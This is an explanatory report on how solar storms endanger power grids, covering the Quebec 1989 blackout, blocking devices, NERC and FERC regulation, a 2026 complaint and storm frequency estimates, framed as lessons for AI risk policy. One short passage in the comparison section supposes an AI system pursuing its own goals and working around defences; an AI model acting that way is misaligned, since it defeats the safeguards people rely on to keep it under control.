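# Solar storm protection for power grids and its lessons for AI risk policy

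## How solar storms endanger power grids, and who is responsible for protection

A geomagnetic storm is a disturbance of the Earth's magnetic field that begins when a cloud of charged material from the sun reaches the planet. Regulators call it a geomagnetic disturbance, or GMD. Most storms cause little more than an aurora and some trouble for radio and satellites. A strong one also drives electric currents through long metal conductors on the ground, such as telegraph wires in the nineteenth century and pipelines, railways and especially high-voltage power lines today. In March 1989, such currents blacked out the Canadian province of Quebec in about a minute and a half. Engineers and regulators have argued ever since about how much worse a larger storm could be and who should prepare for it.

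### From the sun to the transformer

A severe storm usually begins with a coronal mass ejection, a burst of magnetised gas from the sun's outer atmosphere. Kirkham, Makarov and colleagues (2011), in *Geomagnetic Storms and Long-Term Impacts on Power Systems*, a study for the US government, put the mass of one such cloud at 1 to 10 billion tons. The cloud takes 14 to 96 hours to reach Earth, according to the *2012 Special Reliability Assessment Interim Report* from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes the reliability rules for the continent's grid. This cloud causes the harm to the grid. A solar flare often accompanies the ejection, but the flare's radiation, which arrives in about eight minutes, has no significant effect on the grid.

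The harm a cloud does depends partly on the direction of its magnetic field. If that field points south, opposite to the Earth's, the two fields connect and energy from the cloud enters the Earth's magnetic field. This energy strengthens the electrojets, currents of millions of amperes that flow high in the atmosphere where auroras form. As the electrojets change in strength and position, they change the magnetic field on the ground below. By Faraday's law, this induces an electric field, called the geoelectric field, which engineers measure in volts per kilometre (V/km). The geoelectric field is stronger when the magnetic field changes faster, so a large but slow change induces only a weak one.

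Latitude matters because the electrojets normally run near the poles. Bensala and Michlig (2026), in *TPL-007-4 Transmission System Planned Performance for Geomagnetic Disturbance Events*, a briefing for the grid operator PJM, set out the factor that North American planners use to scale a storm to their own location:

α = 0.001 × e^(0.115 × L)

Here L is geomagnetic latitude in degrees, which works like ordinary latitude but reaches 90 at the magnetic pole instead of the geographic one. Planners keep α between 0.1 and 1. At a geomagnetic latitude of 60 degrees, α is about 1, and at 55 degrees it is 0.56. PJM's site in Pennsylvania is at an ordinary latitude of 40 degrees but a geomagnetic latitude of 49 degrees, which gives an α of 0.28. A park in northern California at almost the same ordinary latitude has an α of 0.19.

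The type of rock under a grid can matter as much. For the same magnetic change, ground that conducts poorly produces a stronger electric field at the surface and makes the power line overhead the easier path for the current. *A State-Level Assessment of Space Weather Impact on the Virginia Power Grid* (Verma, Bor et al., 2026) contrasts the resistive rock of the Appalachian Mountains with the conductive sediments of the coastal plain. It cites an earlier survey that estimated the electric field strength that storms would exceed once a century, on average, at sites across the northeastern United States. Virginia had both the highest and the lowest values.

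A transmission line completes the circuit. At each end a transformer connects it to the ground, so the line, the two transformers and the earth between them form a loop. Suppose a line runs for 200 km along a geoelectric field of 2 V/km, and the loop has a total resistance of 2 ohms:

- voltage: 2 V/km × 200 km = 400 V
- current: 400 V ÷ 2 ohms = 200 A
- current in each of the line's three phases: 200 A ÷ 3 ≈ 67 A

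Four hundred volts is tiny for a line built to carry several hundred thousand, and it drives a large current only because the line's resistance is so low. The highest-voltage lines tend to have the lowest resistance, so they are affected most. NERC gives 0.01 to 0.02 ohms per kilometre for a 500 kV line, against 0.04 to 0.06 for a 230 kV line. A line at right angles to the field picks up no voltage. Beyond a certain length, the current stops rising because voltage and resistance increase in proportion.

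Engineers call the result geomagnetically induced current, or GIC. It rises and falls over seconds to hours, while the grid's own current completes 50 or 60 cycles a second. GIC changes so slowly by comparison that it is effectively direct current, which transformers do not work on.

A transformer uses magnetism to change voltage. Alternating current in one coil magnetises an iron core in one direction and then the other, and the changing magnetism induces a voltage in a second coil. Keeping the core magnetised takes very little current, 10 A or less even in a large unit, according to Kirkham and colleagues. An added direct current of 67 A pushes the core's magnetism constantly in one direction. During half of each cycle, this push adds to the normal one and the core reaches the limit of the magnetism it can hold, a condition called half-cycle saturation, and the magnetising current rises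 sharply. During the other half, the two pushes oppose each other and little happens.

Saturation of a transformer's core has three effects. Magnetism leaks out of the core and heats the windings and metal parts around it. The lopsided current contains harmonics, which are components at multiples of the grid's normal frequency and can overload other equipment or make it malfunction. The transformer also draws far more reactive power, which does no useful work but supports the grid's voltage. In an illustration by Bensala and Michlig, 100 A of geomagnetically induced current enters a large transformer and raises its reactive demand from 2 megavars (the unit of reactive power) to between 20 and 30.

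Measurements at lower currents show the same pattern. During a storm in 1979, the utility BC Hydro recorded GIC of up to 10 A per phase on a 500 kV line in British Columbia. Kirkham and colleagues report that the second harmonic rose almost one for one with the GIC, and that the extra reactive demand of one transformer bank was modelled at 15 megavars. The effect also depends on transformer design. In one common type of three-phase transformer, the contributions of the three phases largely cancel in the shared core, but large installations often use three separate single-phase units, where this cancellation does not occur.

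### Two ways for a grid to fail

One danger is voltage collapse. A storm saturates transformers across a whole region at once, and they all draw extra reactive power. The equipment that supplies it, chiefly capacitor banks and devices called static VAR compensators, is sensitive to harmonics, and its protective relays may switch it off when reactive power is most needed. Voltage then sags, more lines disconnect, and the grid blacks out. Most of the hardware survives, so operators can restart the grid in hours or days.

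Solar storms can also damage the transformers themselves. Heat breaks down their insulation, either at once or slowly enough that the fault comes months later. Utilities keep few spares of the largest units, and manufacturers build them to order. Kirkham and colleagues estimate that replacing or rewinding one takes several months to a year, and Verma and colleagues cite a US Department of Energy range of 5 to 16 months, with longer waits when demand is high. A large grid can usually withstand the loss of two or three such transformers, but losing many at once could cause a longer blackout than any of the roughly 900 in the US between 1984 and 2006, none of which lasted more than a month.

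It is hard to tell whether a solar storm caused a transformer to fail. On 6 November 2001, a transformer near Dunedin, New Zealand, failed within a minute of a sudden surge of geomagnetically induced current (GIC). Béland and Small, in *Space Weather Effects on Power Transmission Systems*, doubted that saturation could have overheated it so quickly. They thought earlier wear had probably brought it close to failure and that the storm triggered the failure. A second phase of the same transformer failed in a similar way almost a year later, after an ordinary ground fault.

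The two failures also interact. *Geomagnetic Storms* (Roodman 2015) reports an argument from engineers at the transformer manufacturer ABB that a quick blackout may spare transformers, because they are no longer under stress once the grid shuts down. NERC considered voltage collapse "the far more likely result" of a severe storm. The consultant John Kappenman has argued instead that hundreds of transformers could fail across a continent. Most of the dispute over damage estimates is about whether NERC or Kappenman is right.

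### Quebec, March 1989

Nearly every discussion of the subject starts with the March 1989 storm. *A 21st Century View of the March 1989 Magnetic Storm* (Boteler, 2019) traced it to two coronal mass ejections. The first took more than 54 hours to reach Earth, and the second only about 31. By the timings in *Example of Space Weather effects on Power Grids* (Boteler, 2022), the second struck at 2:43 a.m. Quebec time on 13 March. It set off a surge in the electrojet, which by then lay directly over the province.

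Quebec's grid was vulnerable to the solar storm. Hydro-Québec, the provincial utility, carried power from northern dams to southern cities over 735 kV lines some 1,000 km long, and most of the network stood on the resistive igneous rock of the Canadian Shield. Seven static VAR compensators held up the voltage on the corridor from James Bay. Operators had been correcting voltage swings since the previous evening.

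At 2:44:17 harmonic currents tripped the first compensator. A second tripped two seconds later at the same substation, then four more at 2:44:46 at stations 150 km away, and the last at 2:45:16. Without them the voltage fell and the James Bay lines disconnected. The system, which was serving a load of about 21,350 megawatts, lost 9,450 megawatts of generation at once. Automatic devices began cutting off customers to bring demand back in line with supply, but could not keep up. The grid collapsed at about 2:45:30, though accounts differ by a few seconds.

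About six million people lost power. Restoring it took more than nine hours, according to the utility's statement of 15 March, which appears in the Australian Bureau of Meteorology's *Power Failure in Canada During 1989*. At noon, 17% of customers were still without electricity. Kirkham and colleagues describe a quicker recovery, with all but 3,500 customers back by 11 a.m., but the utility's figures date from two days after the event and are probably more reliable.

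Quebec is a clear example of voltage collapse but a much weaker example of transformers burning out. Two large transformers at a northern power station were damaged during the storm, but NERC attributes this to the voltage surge when the system broke apart, not to GIC. Investigators found that the compensators could have kept running through the storm, but their protective relays were set to trip too early. Hydro-Québec later changed that setting. A better example of direct damage came later in the same storm and much farther south, at the Salem nuclear plant in New Jersey, where induced current overheated a transformer. The owners had a spare, and there was no major blackout.

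Three other storms are often cited. In 1859 the Carrington event, which most researchers regard as the largest on record, disrupted telegraphs in Europe and North America and started fires in some telegraph offices. In May 1921 a storm nearly halted US telegraph traffic between the Atlantic coast and the Mississippi. During a storm in October 2003, a relay in southern Sweden reacted to harmonics and disconnected a line, causing a blackout of 20 to 50 minutes.

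### What can protect a grid

Forecasts and operating procedures come first because they are quick to put in place. In the United States, the Space Weather Prediction Center watches the sun and issues warnings. Grid operators can then postpone maintenance, bring idle lines and generators into service, reduce the load on vulnerable transformers and hold reactive power in reserve. Changing relay settings so that compensators and capacitors stay connected costs little, and NERC thought it "may be the single most important action to prevent voltage collapse". But severe storms are so rare that few operators have handled one, and some of these steps can make matters worse if no one has studied the particular network first.

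Switching goes further, with operators or automatic relays disconnecting a line that is picking up current or a transformer that is about to overheat. Kirkham and colleagues recommended such relays, accepting that they might cause more frequent small outages in exchange for avoiding a catastrophic one. But on a meshed grid, it is hard to know in advance which line or transformer to disconnect.

Islanding applies the same idea to whole regions. Operators split the grid into separate areas, each with enough generation for its own customers, or shut an area down for a few hours until the storm passes. This disconnects the long lines that collect most of the current. But someone has to make the decision before damage is visible, using uncertain forecasts. NERC warned that operators might hesitate to cut off customers and that doing so might lead to lawsuits. Verma and colleagues tested three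 methods of choosing an area to island in Virginia, and only one produced benefits above its costs in all twelve storm scenarios.

The usual blocking device is a capacitor between the transformer's neutral point and the ground. It stops direct current but lets alternating current through, so GIC cannot complete its loop. A resistor in the same place only reduces the flow. In an example from NERC, a 2-ohm resistor raises the resistance of a single-phase loop from 1.15 to 3.15 ohms and cuts the current to 37% of its former value. Blocked current tends to flow through neighbouring transformers instead, so engineers must study the whole network before installing a device. The device also needs a fast bypass that reconnects the ground when a fault occurs. Capacitors in series with a transmission line block GIC as well, and many utilities already have them because they let a long line carry more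 power.

Spare transformers can shorten an outage from months to days if they fit and are close by, though they don't prevent the damage. In Dunedin, the utility restored the circuit within hours because it had a matching unit on hand. Sturdier designs protect the grid more gradually, as they replace worn-out equipment. A utility can specify how much GIC a new transformer must withstand, or order capacitor banks with more margin against harmonics. Proving that a transformer meets such a specification is difficult because a full test means saturating two large units side by side, and in 2012 most factories lacked the power supply for it.

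### Who is responsible

Utilities own most of the equipment and make the first decision about protecting it. They may belong to investors, governments or their own customers. In much of the United States, a regional operator such as PJM runs the transmission network on their behalf and plans for its future.

When an investor-owned utility decides what to spend, it considers whether regulators will let it charge customers for the expense, which is called cost recovery. State commissions set most retail electricity rates and oversee local distribution, while the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates rates for interstate transmission. A utility may therefore have to answer to more than one regulator about a single blocking device.

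Grid reliability has a separate chain of command. The industry's reliability standards were voluntary until the mid-2000s. After a blackout unrelated to solar activity cut off power to much of the northeastern United States and Ontario in August 2003, Congress added section 215 to the Federal Power Act in 2005. Under that section, FERC certifies one organisation to develop and enforce standards for the bulk-power system, meaning the large generators and the transmission network. FERC chose NERC, whose standards the industry drafts and votes on.

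FERC can approve a standard, send it back, or order NERC to produce one on a particular subject, but it cannot write the text itself. For example, in its order *Reliability Standard for Transmission System Planned Performance for Geomagnetic Disturbance Events* (2016), FERC approved a solar storm standard that it had told NERC to prepare in 2013, and also directed NERC to change it. An approved standard binds the companies concerned. NERC can fine violators, and FERC reviews the penalties.

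Federal authority does not cover the whole grid. The U.S. Code excludes local distribution from its definition of the bulk-power system. According to PolicyRisk's summary of the law, *Title 16, §824o*, states keep their powers over safety and reliability unless these conflict with a federal standard, and the law does not apply to Alaska or Hawaii. NERC's standards also apply in much of Canada through agreements with the provinces.

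### The comparison with AI

Catastrophic AI risk is the risk that advanced AI causes mass death, or lasting loss of human control, through misuse, malfunction or its own pursuit of goals. Governing that risk means trying to reduce it through laws, technical standards, company policies and outside checks. Protecting power grids from solar storms seems to involve the same difficulties. In both cases, private companies run the systems and know most about them, a disaster would largely harm other people, and public authorities rely on the industry's expertise when they write rules. Precautions also cost money now, against an event that may not come for decades or at all. But the physics of solar storms is well understood and researchers can study records of past ones, whereas nobody has yet observed an AI catastrophe. A person misusing AI, or an AI system pursuing its own goals, might also work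 around defences, which a storm cannot do.

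## Three explanations for slow protection

The Quebec blackout of March 1989 showed that a solar storm could bring down a modern grid, but FERC did not order mandatory protection standards until May 2013. For the first 16 of those 24 years, no federal body could have done so, because Congress made reliability standards binding only in 2005. This lack of authority does not explain the remaining eight years, or why utilities installed so little hardware after the order. Popik (2016), in *Testimony of the Foundation for Resilient Societies*, told FERC that utilities had installed only one blocking device in the United States.

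Campaigners blame an industry that regulates itself for the slow protection. NERC and the utilities answer that they did roughly what an uncertain risk warranted. Researchers who study rare disasters say that protection comes late whether or not the danger is large.

### A cheap fix that the industry resisted

The people who hold this view belong to a few overlapping groups. John Kappenman, the consultant who predicts mass transformer failures, supplied much of the technical case. Congress created the EMP Commission in 2000 to assess the threat of electromagnetic pulse, the burst of energy from a nuclear weapon exploded high above the Earth. Like a solar storm, the pulse can drive current through power lines. The Foundation for Resilient Societies, a non-profit that Thomas Popik chairs, has taken part in NERC's meetings on solar storms since 2011. The Secure the Grid Coalition, a campaign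 run under the Center for Security Policy, a Washington think tank, has pressed the Department of Energy on the subject since at least 2020.

Popik's testimony illustrates their reasoning. He starts from a 2010 study for Oak Ridge National Laboratory, which he reads as giving a 1% chance each year of a storm that leaves 130 million Americans without power for several years. Over a lifetime, that comes to about a 50% chance. He puts the chance that such a storm would end in catastrophe at "perhaps near 100 percent", and concludes that large numbers of today's children have about a 50% chance of dying early because of a solar storm unless someone protects the grid.

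Popik compares this with the cost of protection. Kappenman thought blocking devices for the US grid would cost about $1 billion, and Popik's own estimate is 58 cents per ratepayer a year for ten years. If Popik is right about both the risk and the cost, any sensible society would buy the protection without hesitation, so someone must be preventing it.

Popik attributes the delay to how the rules are made. Most of the people who vote on a NERC standard represent utilities, and utилities' representatives also have most of the say in electing NERC's board. FERC can send a standard back but cannot write one itself. Popik argued that this process produced a reference storm so mild that nearly every utility could pass by doing paperwork. He also objected that NERC's board had refused his group's request to collect utilities' own measurements of induced current. Advocates of stronger protection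 also had far less money than the industry. Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder that interviewed Kappenman in 2013, reports that he was paying for his travel to NERC meetings out of his savings, and that he said the power industry had plenty of money to oppose regulation.

Popik also suggests a legal motive for utilities to prefer a weak standard. A strict standard would reveal which transformers were vulnerable, and a utility that knew of a weakness and did not fix it might face claims of gross negligence after a blackout. Under a weak standard, a utility could instead defend itself in court by pointing to its compliance. The motive is plausible, but Popik offers it as "one possible answer" and cites no internal document or witness to show that anyone acted on it.

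Nuclear plants make the campaigners' fears more concrete because they need outside power or diesel generators to cool their spent fuel. In February 2011, a month before the Fukushima disaster, the Foundation asked the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to require long-term backup power for spent fuel pools. The commission refused in May 2025, more than 14 years later. Waller and Ellsworth (2025), in *Speed to Power on a Firm Foundation*, a report for the Secure the Grid Coalition, point out that the commission requires only seven days of generator fuel, and that its own staff had named fuel delivery in a long blackout as a concern.

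This explanation accounts well for the weakness of the rules, but two of the claims supporting it are less solid than they look. The first is that independent experts confirmed the danger. Popik cites Oak Ridge as if a national laboratory had done so, but Kappenman did the storm analysis for that study. According to Open Philanthropy, the Department of Homeland Security noted that the more extreme damage estimates all came from Kappenman. The second is that the industry could block protection by itself. FERC's commissioners are presidential appointees who do not answer to utilities, and they approved NERC's standard in 2016 after hearing Popik's objections. Self-regulation can explain a weak draft, but to explain a weak final rule, the campaigners also have to show that FERC wrongly deferred to NERC or lacked the expertise to disagree.

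### A proportionate response to an uncertain risk

NERC and the utilities accept that solar storms are dangerous but disagree with the campaigners about what a severe one would do. In its 2012 interim report, NERC named voltage collapse as the likely result and expected operators to restore power in "hours to days". It acknowledged that other studies had predicted the failure of many large transformers, but said its own task force's work "does not support this result". According to Open Philanthropy, NERC expected serious damage only among older transformers. Utility trade associations, including the Edison Electric Institute, have broadly sided with NERC.

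On this view, companies should study their networks before buying protective devices. The 2012 report recommended better modelling tools for planners, better tools for operators, more exchange with researchers and a review of whether the standards needed strengthening. It did not call for a general programme to install blocking devices. There are good engineering reasons for this order, since neighbouring substations can face very different risks and blocked current tends to move to the next transformer. A company that bought devices before modelling its network could spend most of the money in the wrong places and put some of its transformers at greater risk.

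Early studies seemed to support this. Central Maine Power and the grid operator PJM tested their systems against a draft of NERC's standard. They found that only one of Central Maine's 14 high-voltage transformers and two of PJM's roughly 560 might need protection. A utility would conclude from these results that it had avoided hundreds of unnecessary purchases.

Popik reads the same numbers as proof that the test was broken. The Salem nuclear plant, in PJM's territory, lost a transformer in the March 1989 storm, and another transformer there failed after a smaller storm that September. Yet PJM's study exempted both locations. The objection is serious but not decisive, because a replacement transformer may not share the weakness of the unit that failed. The study cannot settle the dispute, because its result depends on how severe a storm the planners assumed.

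NERC's expectation of a quick recovery also depends on the assumption that a storm will strike only once, which Popik challenges. The October 1989 storm had three peaks over five days, and the effects of the 1859 Carrington event lasted eight days. Operators might use up limited fuel restarting the grid, only for it to collapse again. The telephone and data networks they need to coordinate a restart typically have backup fuel for two or three days. Quebec recovered in about nine hours, but from a single collapse and with neighbouring grids still running, so its recovery is weak evidence about repeated collapses across half a continent.

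Outsiders have tended to find the catastrophic estimates too high without endorsing NERC's confidence. In 2014 Open Philanthropy guessed, with low confidence, that Kappenman's figure of one globally devastating storm every 100 to 200 years overstated the risk. It became more confident after commissioning a closer study. It also warned that the historical record is short and that few researchers have studied how grids respond. A 2011 report for the OECD, a group of rich countries, concluded that the threat was poorly understood.

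Poor understanding supports NERC's case for doing studies, but it does less to excuse how slowly NERC did them. Whatever the size of the risk, it costs little to change the relay settings that brought down Quebec's voltage equipment, or to write down what operators should do when a warning arrives. Yet operating procedures did not become mandatory until 2014, 25 years after the blackout. If the response was proportionate, the cheapest measures should have come early.

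### Incentives that delay protection whatever the risk

A third group of researchers, most of whom do not write about power grids, would expect that delay without assuming that anyone acted in bad faith or that the danger is small.

Jonathan Wiener, a legal scholar at Duke University, gave the problem a name in *The Tragedy of the Uncommons* (2016). In the familiar tragedy of the commons, people overuse a shared resource such as a fishery, but they can see the damage mounting and may learn to cooperate. Rare catastrophes give them no such chance. Wiener identifies three causes of neglect:

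- People judge how likely something is by how easily they can recall an example, and almost nobody can recall an extreme solar storm.
- Concern does not grow in step with the number of victims. A single named person in danger can move the public more than a forecast of a million deaths.
- Courts and markets punish carelessness after the harm is done. If the harm is large enough, the company responsible goes bankrupt, or the courts themselves stop working, so the threat of punishment deters too little.

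The last of these seems to conflict with Popik's theory, which is that utilities fear lawsuits so much that they weakened a standard to avoid them. Wiener's argument implies that utilities have too little to fear from lawsuits over the very worst events. Both could be true, since a company might worry a great deal about being sued for a regional blackout and hardly at all about being sued for a continental one that would bankrupt it anyway.

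In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009), Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra tested whether voters reward disaster preparation. They compared federal disaster spending with county-level results in US presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. The president's party gained votes where the government had spent more on disaster relief, but Healy and Malhotra detected no gain where it had spent more on preparation. They also compared preparedness spending with later damage, and estimated that each dollar spent on preparation saved about $15 in future losses. Politicians who want to be re-elected therefore have an incentive to spend on relief rather than preparation, even though this costs the public far more.

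The finding applies only partly to the grid. Healy and Malhotra studied elected politicians spending tax money, mostly on hazards such as floods and hurricanes that happen often enough for people to measure the savings. Appointed commissioners and company managers make most decisions about transformers, and electricity customers pay. The $15 figure is also an average over programmes that already existed. A blocking device might save more than that or nothing at all, depending on how often extreme storms occur.

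*The Ostrich Paradox* (2017), by Howard Kunreuther and Robert Meyer of the Wharton School, looks at individuals and firms instead. It lists six habits of mind that lead people to prepare too little: myopia, amnesia, optimism, inertia, simplification and herding. Homeowners, for example, often buy flood insurance after a flood and drop it a few years later if there hasn't been another. Several of the six fit a utility well. Protection against a 100-year storm has about a 5% chance of being needed within five years, and many executives don't stay in a job that long. And if no other utility has installed blocking devices, the first to do so has to explain the expense to its regulator without a precedent to cite.

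Kunreuther and Meyer recommend, among other remedies, describing the same risk over a longer period. A 1% annual chance sounds negligible, but over 25 years it becomes 22%. Popik did the same when he presented his 1% a year as one chance in two over a child's lifetime. Both calculations are correct and make the risk easier to take seriously, but they cannot show that the 1% was right.

Quebec's behaviour fits this account. After the 1989 blackout, the Canadian side spent $1.2 billion on equipment to make the province's grid more robust, according to a figure cited by Open Philanthropy, while utilities that had come through the same storm with little damage spent far less. But Quebec also sits at a high latitude on resistive rock, so a purely rational planner would have spent more there too. Explaining delay by incentives generally has this problem, because people who neglect a rare danger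 look much the same from outside as people who have correctly judged a danger to be minor. Wiener warns that precaution against one rare catastrophe can divert money from a worse one or create new risks.

### The 2026 complaint

On 9 March 2026 the campaigners at the Center for Security Policy and Secure the Grid Coalition put their case to FERC again. Their *Complaint and Petition* (2026) relied on the section of the Federal Power Act that lets anyone ask FERC to order a new or changed reliability standard. They called NERC's current standard, TPL-007-4, "the lowest common denominator" that could win enough votes from the companies it regulates. They also accused the standard's drafters of deliberately leaving out the storm of May 1921, which they said had produced a field of 20 V/km.

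They asked FERC to require every company under NERC's rules to test its equipment against a field of 85 V/km, assuming fully loaded transformers and allowing for their age and condition. They also asked for cost recovery for this survey and for any protection up to the same level, but they did not ask FERC to make blocking devices compulsory. In effect, they accepted NERC's principle that studies come first, but disputed how severe a storm or attack the studies should assume and who would pay for any protection that followed.

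The groups argued for the request by claiming that protection would pay for itself. They estimated that it would cost about $4 billion, and that harmonics from ordinary solar activity already cause $10 billion in damage each year. They also raised a newer worry about the data centres that run AI systems. Many of these switch to backup power when they detect a disturbance, and the sudden loss of thousands of megawatts of demand could destabilise a grid already strained by a storm.

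The groups' most technical argument was against relying on operating procedures. When a circuit breaker opens, an electric arc keeps current flowing between its contacts until the alternating current next passes through zero, which happens 120 times a second on the American grid. Current induced by a solar storm shifts the wave to one side. If the shift is larger than the wave's peak, the current never reaches zero and the arc may not go out. Cutting off customers makes this more likely because it reduces the alternating current. The groups concluded that an emergency shutdown might destroy the breakers meant to carry it out, and said nobody had tested such a shutdown under these conditions.

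The physics is right, but its importance depends on the strength of the field. In the earlier example, a field of 2 V/km drives about 67 A through each phase of a 200 km line. The wave would then fail to reach zero only if the line was carrying less than about 47 A of alternating current, which is close to idle for a high-voltage line. A field of 85 V/km would induce about 2,800 A per phase, enough to cause the problem on a heavily loaded line.

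New Hampshire legislators backed the complaint in comments dated 28 March, which the Secure the Grid Coalition (2026) published. The comments included HB 1723, a state bill that would have the energy department investigate how vulnerable New Hampshire's transformers are. The bill contrasts the 85 V/km figure with the roughly 3 V/km that NERC's standard requires planners in New Hampshire to model, and says that relying on operating procedures is "no longer justified" now that validated hardware exists.

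NERC asked FERC to reject the complaint. According to RTO Insider's *NERC Pushes Back on GIC Complaint* (2026), a report in the electricity trade press, NERC maintained that its existing standards were sufficient. FERC had denied the complaint by the end of August. The law gave FERC wide discretion to do so, since FERC may order a new standard only if it "considers" one appropriate.

Commissioner David Rosner agreed with the denial and added a short statement (FERC, 2026). He stressed that the standards cover "naturally occurring, solar-induced" disturbances and protect the grid against the high end of what a once-in-a-century storm would bring. He found it encouraging that NERC was on its fourth version, and urged the industry, academics and government to keep improving how they monitor and model storms.

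The standard's fourth version shows that work has continued, but the campaigners would say it shows little else. Waller and Ellsworth complain that NERC has kept the same reference storm, with a peak field of 8 V/km, through every revision. That is true of the main test, but NERC did add to it. FERC approved the second version in 2018 partly because it dealt better with places where a storm's field is locally much stronger.

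Rosner also dated FERC's original instruction to 2016, but FERC issued it three years earlier, in Order No. 779, which the complaint dates to 16 May 2013. He may have been thinking of Order No. 830, which approved the standard's first version in 2016. The error matters here because it understates by three years the delay that the complainants were objecting to.

### Solar storms and nuclear pulses

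The figure of 85 V/km describes the electric field that a nuclear explosion high above the atmosphere could produce at ground level, not the field from a solar storm. It comes from a standard updated in May 2025 by the International Electrotechnical Commission, which publishes technical standards for electrical equipment. The standard gives engineers a field to test against but does not require anyone to protect a grid.

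Such an explosion produces a pulse in stages. The first, E1, lasts a tiny fraction of a second and damages electronics. The last, E3, continues for up to a few minutes, disturbs the Earth's magnetic field much as a solar storm does, and drives the same kind of current through transformers. Soviet scientists measured its effects in 1962, when they exploded a weapon over what is now Kazakhstan and damaged parts of the electricity grid. Waller and Ellsworth report that the EMP Commission's scientists later obtained Russian data on those tests and worked out a peak field of 66 V/km.

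E3 resembles a solar storm, but its field is strongest towards the equator, whereas a solar storm's field is strongest near the poles and weakens towards the equator. Under NERC's formula, a planner in southern Florida would test for about 0.8 V/km before adjusting for the local rock, around a hundredth of the field the complaint proposed. A solar storm can also heat a transformer for hours, while E3 delivers a much larger current for a much shorter time.

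Campaigners gained some advantages by linking solar storms with electromagnetic pulse (EMP) attacks. Congress gave them a hearing on national security grounds that it might never have given them for a natural hazard alone. They could also draw on the EMP Commission's scientists and official reports. The same device can block the slow currents from either source, so a buyer gets some protection against both for one price. Waller and Ellsworth add that protecting the grid would make an attack less tempting to an enemy.

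Combining the solar and nuclear threats has caused more problems as the request has become more specific. A neutral blocking device does not stop E1 from damaging relays and control systems, so a grid that could survive 85 V/km of E3 might still fail in a nuclear attack. Asking electricity customers to pay for defence against a foreign military is also a different political request from asking them to pay for storm protection, which most people would regard as part of running a grid. The complaint also argued that a test for a 100-year storm should take account of the largest storm of the past century or so. This solar argument deserved an answer on its merits, but the choice of 85 V/km made it easy for FERC to avoid giving one, because Rosner could reply that the standards deal with natural storms.

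The pairing doesn't fully explain the campaigners' failures, because they had also lost when they argued about solar storms alone. The Foundation for Resilient Societies asked FERC to reconsider its approval of NERC's operating procedures. FERC refused in *Order No. 797-A* (2014), partly because the Foundation's arguments concerned a later stage of the rules. When that stage arrived, Popik testified only about solar storms and asked FERC to send the new standard back to NERC, but FERC approved it. The nuclear comparison probably helped the campaigners get attention and hurt them in 2026, but a complaint about solar storms alone might well have failed too.

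### Where the explanations disagree

Four factual questions separate the three accounts.

1. **How likely is an extreme storm?** The campaigners need a probability of around 1% a year or higher for a storm that could disable a continental grid. NERC's case gets stronger as that number falls. The argument from incentives predicts delay at any value, but the delay only matters much if the value is not tiny.
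2. **How much damage would it do?** If hundreds of transformers would burn out, even a small probability justifies a large expense. If the grid would collapse first and restart within days, cheap measures may be enough.
3. **What would protection cost, and who would pay?** The charge that industry resisted an obvious bargain fails if blocking devices are expensive or work badly. If they are cheap but the company that buys them cannot recover the cost, incentives explain the delay better than obstruction does.
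4. **Did the industry's control over the drafting weaken the standards?** Campaigners expect to find technical choices that moved in the utilities' favour without good scientific reasons. NERC would expect each choice to stand up to outside review, including the choice of reference storm.

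## How likely is an extreme storm?

Scientists have consistently measured the size of geomagnetic storms only since 1957. No storm in that time has matched the Carrington event of 1859, so researchers have to estimate how often such storms occur by extrapolating from smaller ones. The best-known estimates put the chance of another Carrington-size storm at about 0.3% to 12% per decade, even though most rely on much the same data.

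Some researchers give a return period instead. A storm with a return period of T years has a 1/T chance of occurring in any one year, so the chance of at least one in a decade is:

1 − (1 − 1/T)^10

The chance of at least one storm in a ten-year period is 9.6% for a 100-year storm and 3.9% for a 250-year storm. A return period is a long-run average, so it doesn't predict when the next storm will come. Slashdot's *Where a Massive Solar Storm Could Take Down the US Power Grid* (2026) reports that the geophysicist Anna Kelbert told CNN the next extreme storm could come "as soon as a week from now, or centuries later".

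### Measuring a storm

The usual measure of a storm's overall size is the disturbance storm-time index, or Dst. During a storm, charged particles circling the Earth form a ring of current high above the equator. The ring's magnetic field opposes the Earth's, so magnetometers at low latitudes record a weaker field. Dst is the hourly average of this drop, in nanoteslas (nT), at four observatories: Hermanus in South Africa, Kakioka in Japan, Honolulu, and San Juan in Puerto Rico. On a quiet day the index stays between −20 and +20 nT. In March 1989 it reached −589 nT, the lowest value since the series began. Researchers often omit the minus sign, so that a bigger number means a bigger storm.

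*Web application for retrospective geomagnetic storm detection, main phase analysis* (2026) counts only 27 very large storms, of 250 nT or more, between 1964 and May 2026. One of the latest, in May 2024, caused auroras across much of the United States and Europe. *The Probability of the May 2024 Geomagnetic Superstorm* (2025) classes it as only a 1-in-12.5-year event by size, but a 1-in-41-year event by duration.

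Dst is also an imperfect guide to a storm's effect on a grid, because two storms with the same Dst can change the magnetic field near power lines at quite different rates. Researchers use Dst mainly because it is the best long record they have.

### The size of the 1859 storm

Nobody computed Dst in 1859, so estimates of it rely mainly on readings from the Colaba observatory in Bombay. Staff there read the instruments by eye, every hour in calm conditions and every few minutes during parts of the storm. At 06:20 Universal Time on 2 September, just after an unexplained gap in the more frequent readings, they recorded a drop that works out at 1,821 nT. An early estimate treated the lowest reading as Dst and put the storm at 1,760 nT. Dst is an hourly average, however, so later researchers averaged the Bombay readings over the hour and got about 850 nT. Most forecasts of "another Carrington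 event" use the 850 nT figure.

Love and colleagues (2024), in *On the uncertain intensity estimate of the 1859 Carrington storm*, compared modern storms with what individual observatories recorded during them. They found that only about one in a million storms of Carrington size would produce a local reading as large as the suspicious one from Bombay at that time of day. Either some other current in the upper atmosphere affected Bombay, or the measurement was wrong. Including the reading raises their best estimate of the storm's intensity from 866 to 964 nT and its return period from 445 to about 1,003 years, which lowers the chance of a repeat from 2.2% to 1.0% per decade.

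The same researchers point out that it would be worse news for us if the 1859 storm was weaker than estimated. The damage to telegraphs is documented, so this would mean that a smaller storm can cause that much damage, and smaller storms happen more often.

Reports of auroras provide a separate check, because auroras move closer to the equator in bigger storms. By this measure, *Temporal and Spatial Evolutions of a Large Sunspot Group* (2019) finds the Carrington event comparable to the storms of February 1872 and May 1921. *The Extreme Space Weather Event of 1872 February* (2025) puts the 1872 storm at 834 nT or more, on a conservative reading of the magnetic records. Another reconstruction puts the 1921 storm at about 907 ± 132 nT. If these figures are right, three storms of roughly Carrington size struck within 62 years, and none in the 105 years since.

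### How the shape of the tail changes the answer

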